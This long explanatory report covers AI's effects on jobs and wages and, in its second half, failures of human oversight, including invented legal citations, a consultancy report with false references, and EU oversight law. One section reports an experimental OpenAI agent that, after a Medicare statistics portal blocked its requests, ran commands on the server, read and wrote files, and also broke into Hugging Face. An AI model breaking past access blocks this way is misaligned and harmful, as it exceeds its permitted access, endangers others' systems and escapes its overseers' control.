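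The US tax system might encourage companies to automate too much. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. A company with a thousand employees also generates payroll and income taxes that a company with no employees avoids. Automation can therefore be cheaper for a company even when it is no more efficient.

### Tasks lost and tasks created

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe production as a set of tasks that either people or machines do. Automation moves tasks from people to machines (the displacement effect). Technology also creates new tasks that people do better than machines, which brings labour back (the reinstatement effect). Automation can help workers too, because cheaper production raises demand for the tasks that people still do.

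The effect on pay depends on the balance:

total wages = labour's share of income × total output.

If automation cut workers' share of income from 60% to 54%, total wages would fall unless output grew by more than 11% (0.60/0.54 ≈ 1.11). Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that US employment growth slowed over three decades because automation displaced workers faster, particularly in manufacturing, while new tasks appeared more slowly and productivity grew less.

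*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by economists working with Anthropic, applies similar reasoning to AI, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026). In its "substantial" scenario for 2030, AI does three quarters of its work with no person involved. In its "extreme" scenario, AI fully automates 90% of the tasks it affects and does about half of all office, professional and management work. The last two columns below follow from the published figures if labour would otherwise have kept its 60% share.

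| Scenario | Output compared with no AI | Labour's share | Total wages | Income of capital owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | +8.3% | 56.1% | +1.3% | +19% |
| Extreme | +32.4% | 45.2% | −0.3% | +81% |

In the extreme scenario, the economy is a third larger but workers as a group earn no more. Wages in office and professional work fall by 11.5%, wages in other work rise by 33.6%, and 11.9% of workers are unemployed. The economists present these as scenarios, not forecasts.

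### Which technologies favour workers

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They distinguish five types.

| What the technology does | Example | Effect on workers |
|---|---|---|
| Makes workers faster at tasks they already do | Electric cable stripper | Unclear, because prices may fall as output rises |
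| Makes machines better at tasks they already do | A faster cable stripper | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Automates a task | A robot that installs cables | Existing expertise loses value |
| Lets less expert workers do an expert's task | A sensor that reads blood oxygen without a lab test | Newcomers gain and experts may lose |
| Creates new tasks | Fibre-optic networks | New expertise gains value |

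Only technologies that create new tasks count as clearly pro-worker, so augmenting workers does not guarantee that they benefit. The same tool can help one worker and hurt another. US employment of taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by about 60% between 2000 and 2018, while their earnings fell relative to the average. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute both changes mostly to ride-hailing apps, which let people drive for a living without knowing the streets. The call-centre AI assistant, which helped novices most, could similarly lower experienced agents' relative pay.

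New tasks don't necessarily go to the people who lost the old ones. After 1980, automation displaced many factory and clerical workers, but much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often required more education.

Acemoglu and colleagues think companies invest too little in pro-worker AI. Managers may automate well-paid tasks to weaken workers' bargaining position, even when this lowers productivity. Developers focus on automation because they know how to sell it and because many want to build machines that surpass people at everything. The nine policies in the paper include public investment in AI for health care and education, tax reform, stronger competition law and protection against companies that take workers' expertise without paying for it.

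They also argue that AI will usually work better as a collaborator, because an automated system must be almost flawless to be useful. This standard is too strict, since an automated system only has to beat the available alternative by enough to justify its cost. Waymo's cars make mistakes, but on city streets they injure people much less often than human drivers do.

The economist Joshua Gans finds a contradiction in the definition of pro-worker AI. Expertise earns high pay partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people the same abilities tends to lower that pay. Universal education likewise made literacy less valuable to the few who already had it, but nobody considers universal education bad for workers. Gans also objects that most of the proposed policies have no clear connection to a market failure that produces the wrong kind of AI. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public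 Policy* (2026), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, adds that technology's effects on jobs depend on millions of business decisions that policymakers can't reliably steer.

Cheaper output can also increase demand for workers. Brynjolfsson notes that jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, but airlines employed more pilots because so many more people flew. If AI doubles what each worker produces, employment rises only if customers buy more than twice as much.

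If a person with AI outperforms the AI alone by enough to cover the person's wages, a company has reason to keep the person without any new policy. If the AI alone does the job just as well for less money, a company that keeps people anyway has higher costs than its competitors. The bargaining-power argument is therefore mainly a reason to change taxes or rules, and it gives an individual employer little reason to choose augmentation.

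### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known employment data come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first released in August 2025. The paper uses records from ADP, a US payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help with or take over.

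They found no sign of mass job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% overall and by 4% in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than letting more of them go.

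The researchers then used Anthropic's records of whether people use Claude to automate or augment each occupation's tasks. Young workers' employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation of additional automation. More augmentation had no clear link to their employment, but was associated with a 2.4% rise for workers aged 41 to 49.

Critics have proposed several other causes for the gap, and the researchers tested how much of it remained after adjusting for them. The table compares employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed groups.

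| Adjustment | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Exposure to interest-rate rises | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 (could be chance) |
| All three | 8.0 (could be chance) |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, but this is hard to interpret. Schooling disrupted by the pandemic may have made young graduates less attractive to employers. AI may also be best at the kind of knowledge universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

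*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), a reply to critics, argues that interest rates are a poor explanation for the decline in entry-level hiring. The role of remote work is still disputed. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that it explained much more of the decline.

Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, so some fall was likely. But the boom had faded by November 2022, and the decline then continued for more than three years. The smaller gap in national data is a harder problem. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP records but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where it could be zero. ADP's client base overrepresents large companies and exposed occupations. But a study by Tucker, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, found a pattern similar to ADP's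 in government administrative data.

The researchers do not claim that AI caused the decline. Even if it did, the data could not show whether AI took over beginners' tasks (automation) or helped senior staff do them (augmentation), though the result is the same for a graduate looking for work.

### What the labels in use logs mean

The comparison of automating and augmenting uses depends on how Claude labels conversations. Anthropic counts a conversation as automation if the user either hands over a whole task or works with Claude in what the company calls a feedback loop.

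Conversations on Claude.ai have stayed almost evenly split between augmentation and automation. In November 2025, 52% counted as augmentation and 45% as automation, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. Augmentation reached 53% in February 2026, PPC Land reports. Businesses that build Claude into their own software had automated a far larger share of their use, but that share fell sharply by February. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how Anthropic classified workflows. Claude Code, which splits a programming job into many small requests, had also come to make up much of this traffic.

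Some labels are debatable. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) gives "edit this email…make it more casual" as an example of a feedback loop, which counts as automation even though the user still takes part by reading the draft and asking for a change. The label also depends on the product. The median chat that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt.

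The logs therefore record how people divide work with the AI during a conversation, but not what happens to their jobs. A marketing manager who delegates every first draft to AI might use the time saved to meet more customers, or might lose a junior writer from the team.

### Fewer hires, few layoffs

Companies describe the same pattern as the payroll data. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. According to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*, only two companies said AI had eliminated a role and cost someone a job. About two thirds said they had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, ten had hired more, and nine had cut contractors such as outsourced support agents. The companies were Anthropic's customers, not a representative sample, and managers may be reluctant to admit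 replacing staff.

Anthropic's hiring has changed in the same direction. Junior technical jobs fell from 27% to 9% of hiring, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs*. Employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so senior staff using AI may have taken over some of the junior work.

Some companies have replaced customer-service staff with AI and then changed their minds. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 agents. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, but reversed the decision in August. The workers' union said call volumes had been rising.

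These cases show that employers can overestimate an AI, but not how often they do, because companies that replaced staff without trouble rarely make the news. Both reversals also involved much weaker AI than companies can buy in late 2026.

### How much AI can do alone

The Remote Labor Index measures automation more directly than usage logs do. Mazeika and colleagues, who introduced it in October 2025, gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. Evaluators judged whether each result was at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

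At a 41.3% success rate, nearly six in ten results still fall short, and clients have to check the work to find them. Clients would also check a human freelancer's work, so this adds little cost. The main cost is paying someone to redo the failures.

In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI published results from testing six models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Its graders gave Fable 5.2 an average of 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

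The results of the two tests are compatible. Freelance clients usually specify what they want, whereas a researcher often has to work out which result matters. A model that does most of every task but never finishes one to the required standard is useful to an employee who can complete the work. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, so they would be poor judges of whether that output was good enough. However, Epoch's tasks come from one small organisation, and the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year shows how quickly such results can go out of date.

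### What workers want

Workers want both automation and augmentation, depending on the task. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao et al., 2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers about tasks they do themselves. They favoured automating 46% of the tasks, often to free time for more valuable work. In 47 of 104 occupations, the most common preference was an equal partnership between the worker and the AI.

In Anthropic's 2026 survey, about 9,700 Claude users said what they hoped an economy with AI would look like in ten years. Over half described meaningful work in collaboration with AI, just over half wanted AI to take over tedious work, and about a third hoped for widely shared gains.

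In a survey of regular Claude users, only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%. Users who delegated the most were the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects. They may have delegated more because they were already enthusiastic, and the survey left out infrequent users and people who don't use Claude. In a broader US survey that Acemoglu and colleagues cite, 42% of workers who used AI on the job expected it to reduce their opportunities, compared with 30% of those who didn't use it.

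### Checking work that pay does not reflect

AI can add tasks to a job even when it speeds up the main one. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce. Employees instead build tools to monitor the agents. Business Today reports that sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% to 22% of the total between autumn 2025 and spring 2026.

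At UCI Health in California, 73 clinicians made 1,804 edits to AI-drafted notes from 200 patient visits, or about nine per visit, according to *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*. They corrected details of symptoms, medications and diagnoses, among other things. The researchers did not time the edits, so the figures don't show whether the clinicians saved time overall.

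*Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a review of AI's risks to workers, cites an analysis of 164,000 workers at 1,111 employers, which found that AI increases the speed, density and complexity of work. TechRadar's *New report on AI adoption warns workers could face more complex responsibilities* describes an article in *Occupational Medicine* whose researchers worry that pay will not rise to match the more complex work. Employers may think AI has made a job easier while employees spend more time correcting the AI.

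The payroll data are consistent with this concern but don't confirm it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between jobs more and less exposed to AI. Among people who stayed with the same employer, inflation-adjusted base pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs. Their figures leave out bonuses and shares, which are largest in the most exposed occupations, and payroll records don't include time spent checking AI output.

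## Case reports of missed AI errors, and the laws that require oversight

Case reports show how human checks on AI fail at work. Lawyers have relied on AI to check its own citations, a government department published a report without noticing that some of its sources did not exist, and nobody was watching when an AI agent broke into a government website. European law requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but critics argue that such rules make people responsible for a job they cannot do, so they get blamed when they fail.

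### Invented court citations

Language models sometimes invent court decisions, with plausible names, dates and quotations. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York in which two lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real, and the answer was yes. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions and told the court. Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned both lawyers, according to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

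Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). He leaves out most cases where this was only alleged. By November 23, 2026, the database held 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, often because they cannot get a lawyer.

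In the trademark case *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, three rounds of AI review did not keep false citations out of a defence lawyer's brief. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes the rulings. The brief, filed in June 2025, cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. The lawyer had found cases through an internet search and never looked up the citations himself. When Judge Katherine Polk Failla ordered him to explain, his response contained another false citation, and so did a further brief that he proposed while the matter was pending.

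In February 2026 the judge found that the lawyer had acted in bad faith and entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case. In October she awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the attorney who had reported the problem. She objected only to the lawyer's refusal to verify what he filed, not to the use of AI.

Three rounds of AI review gave little more assurance than one unless the reviewing AI looked the cases up in court records. At two minutes per citation, the lawyer could have checked all 60 in two hours. Software can do much of this checking, and the Free Law Project, a US nonprofit, offers free tools that compare citations with court records. But searching for a case name catches only invented cases. The brief also attributed false quotations to real cases, and a lawyer has to read the decision to find those or to notice that the decision does not support the argument.

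Judges have made the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal judge in Mississippi whose order against the state's limits on teaching about diversity cited a decision that did not exist, named the wrong parties and attributed statements to fictitious people. A law clerk had used AI, and the judge admitted that the draft should never have gone on the court's docket. The judge's review could have caught the errors, but it did not stop the draft from becoming an order. Lawyers for the state pointed out the errors. In October 2026 an appeals court moved the case to another judge.

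### A consultancy report with false references

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report by the consultancy Deloitte on the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The report cost about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book he had never heard of, attributed to a colleague but with a title outside her field. The book did not exist, and Rudge found about 20 errors in the report, including references to other nonexistent works and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

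Deloitte issued a corrected version in October that disclosed the use of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte also agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

Deloitte and the department both had staff who could have caught the errors before publication. But an argument can still make sense with a false reference in it, so someone reading for the argument can easily miss it. Rudge caught the error because he knew the supposed author's work. The raters on X who approved health notes with irrelevant sources may have made a similar mistake by treating the presence of a citation as evidence.

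The department's defence is partly reasonable, since a recommendation can be sound even if a footnote is false. The Mississippi judge likewise called the errors in the order clerical. But a client who buys an independent review is paying for evidence as well as conclusions, and false references make it hard for outsiders to tell which conclusions the evidence supports.

### An agent that nobody was watching

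In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model on research questions. One question was how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The model was supposed to use published statistics. When a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked some of its requests, the model found a way to run commands on the server. It read internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

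Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages released in parliament.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a government inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
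| September 11 | Staff at the agency that runs Medicare find the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm that the portal is vulnerable | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| September 24 | The prime minister announces it | 97 |

In the other cases, a person approved an AI's work without checking it properly, but in this one nobody approved the agent's steps, and the government's security staff did not notice the breach. OpenAI found it only because its agents had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, which led OpenAI to review past activity. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

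Kwon said OpenAI had waited to tell the government because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Even so, the September email was inaccurate. It said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the company's statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

The review covered billions of agent runs, too many for staff to read. At one minute each, a single billion would take a person about 1,900 years without sleep. OpenAI used AI models to help search the records, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. It has also begun monitoring models during tests, with an alarm that goes off if one uses the internet in a forbidden way. Kwon said the monitoring allowed the company to report a later breach to New South Wales within 48 hours, according to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza. "Musimy jeszcze wiele zrobić, aby odbudować zaufanie"*.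 The alarm is a form of deferral, so it can miss misconduct that the software does not recognise.

### What a count of cases leaves out

Case reports can show how a failure happened but not how often such failures happen, because people report only the errors that somebody noticed. Suppose judges or opposing lawyers notice invented citations in 60 court filings. A database would list 60 cases whether 100 filings contained invented citations or 1,000 did.

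The reports also leave out successful checks. When a lawyer finds a false citation in a draft and deletes it, there is no case to report. The cases above all became public because the people responsible for the work failed to stop the error before it had effects, so these cases are not evidence that such checks usually fail.

Trends in Charlotin's quarterly count are hard to interpret. The count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI tools, which is plausible, but judges may also have become less likely to write about a familiar problem. The latest figures will also probably rise as more decisions come to light. The database held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating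 Overworked Judges* (2025). Subtracting the 2026 cases from the current total leaves about 940, so Charlotin seems to have found some 230 older cases since then.

Counts in Britain depend just as much on who is counting. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October. The Guardian found at least 25 in England and Wales in 2026 and noted that the authorities publish no official figures, according to GSMinfo's *У британських судах знайшли десятки справ із вигаданими ШІ законами*.

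AI legal research systems that retrieve real documents before answering still gave invented or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time, according to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Nobody knows how many of those errors lawyers would have removed before filing, so these rates don't show how well lawyers' checks work. Measuring that would require a random sample of AI drafts, the filings that lawyers made from them, and an independent check of every citation in both.

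### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that ranks job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or helps decide who gets welfare benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

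- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

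These rules do not apply yet. They were to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the EU amended the Act in 2026. They will now start on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and toys.

Even then, Article 14 would cover few cases like those above. The list of high-risk uses does not include lawyers' briefs or consultants' reports. It includes AI intended for a court's own legal research, but probably not a general chatbot that a clerk uses. The Act also exempts most research and testing done before a system goes on the market, and OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal at that stage.

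Requiring overseers to be aware of automation bias does not ensure that they will catch AI errors. In the trial in Pakistan, doctors trained to evaluate AI answers still scored lower when the advice contained planted errors. Awareness also does not give an overseer the time or information to find an error. An employer could meet the requirement with a training course, though a regulator could reasonably question whether oversight is "effective" if staff approve nearly everything.

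Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A bank's automatic refusal of a loan is an example. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

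Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so organisations may be tempted to avoid it by adding a person who changes nothing. EU data protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidelines that require meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to grant credit. A bank employee's formal approval therefore does not necessarily take the score outside Article 22.

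### Critics of oversight rules

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of algorithms in government. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that all of them depend on abilities that people mostly lack. Research shows that people often follow wrong advice, reject correct advice and misjudge an algorithm's accuracy.

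He then argues that the policies do harm by making flawed tools look acceptable. Suppose a welfare agency wants to buy a system that wrongly flags many families for fraud. Without an oversight rule, the agency would have to defend the system's accuracy, but with one, it can answer that a caseworker makes every final decision. The vendor can say its product only gives advice. If the caseworker approves a wrong flag, both can blame the caseworker, and nobody has to fix the system.

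The evidence supports Green's first claim only in part. Bail judges mostly did worse than the algorithm they overruled, but child welfare workers in Allegheny County followed wrong scores less often than right ones. People can sometimes oversee an algorithm, but a law cannot assume that they will. That is enough to support his second claim, because an agency that never tests its caseworkers can use their presence as a defence whether or not they catch errors.

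In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the nearest operator can absorb the moral and legal blame when something goes wrong, which protects the system and its makers, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

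In March 2018 a self-driving test car run by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber had earlier cut the staff in each test car from two to one, and federal investigators criticised the company for not doing enough to counter drivers' complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was at fault, but Uber shared responsibility because it had given one person a monotonous job that people do badly.

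People can also blame the AI. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, objects to describing OpenAI's agents as "going rogue" in the Hugging Face breach, because the phrase treats their autonomy as the cause. OpenAI had trained the agents to persist, let them choose their methods and created the conditions that allowed them to extend their access.

### Testing, review and responsibility

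One answer to Green is to test whether overseers succeed. An agency could plant errors in a small share of the cases its staff review, and correct any they miss before a decision goes out. If caseworkers caught 120 of 200 planted errors, the agency could estimate that they catch roughly 53% to 67% of errors of that kind. It would also have to count the correct answers they changed. Airports already use similar software, which inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. Article 14 does not explicitly require such a test, but a regulator could ask for one as evidence that oversight works.

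Green proposes moving from human to institutional oversight. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case and approve or reject it before the agency adopted the tool. This would give people time to study the system's error rate before the main decision, and could stop a tool that no caseworker could supervise. The process is slow, however, and the agency would still need audits afterwards in case the error rate rose.

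In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Johann Laux (2023) accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, but treats this as a problem of institutional design. He proposes principles borrowed from democratic government, such as requiring overseers to justify their decisions, limiting their time in the role and having several people decide together. None of these guarantees that an overseer knows the right answer, and several people who trust the same AI may all miss the same error.

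Others defend human oversight because somebody has to answer for a decision, and an AI cannot be fined or lose its licence. Courts follow this principle when they sanction lawyers for invented citations. Elish's objection is weak in these cases because the lawyer chose to use the AI and could have looked up every case. It is much stronger for a caseworker who sees only a risk score and has two minutes per file. Holding people responsible is fair, and likely to improve their checking, only if they had a realistic chance of catching the error. Sanctions can also fall on someone other than the person at fault, as in *Flycatcher*, where the lawyer's client lost the case.

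After the Medicare breach, Australia chose to put more of the responsibility on developers. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government accepted all the recommendations of its review, including compulsory incident reporting and a regulator that can impose large penalties, and plans to introduce a bill in 2027. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports that one recommendation is a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply to a developer whose model does harm if the developer did not take reasonable steps to stop it. The offence would give developers a reason to make their safeguards work, and prosecutors would not have to find an individual who was supposed to be overseeing the model.

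Britain wants governments to agree on principles first. On November 30, 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always remain in control of AI. His office said Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks, and disclosure of risks and incidents. Governments can easily endorse human control in general terms. Green's criticism would apply to the compact too, unless it required evidence that the people in control can detect and stop a failure.
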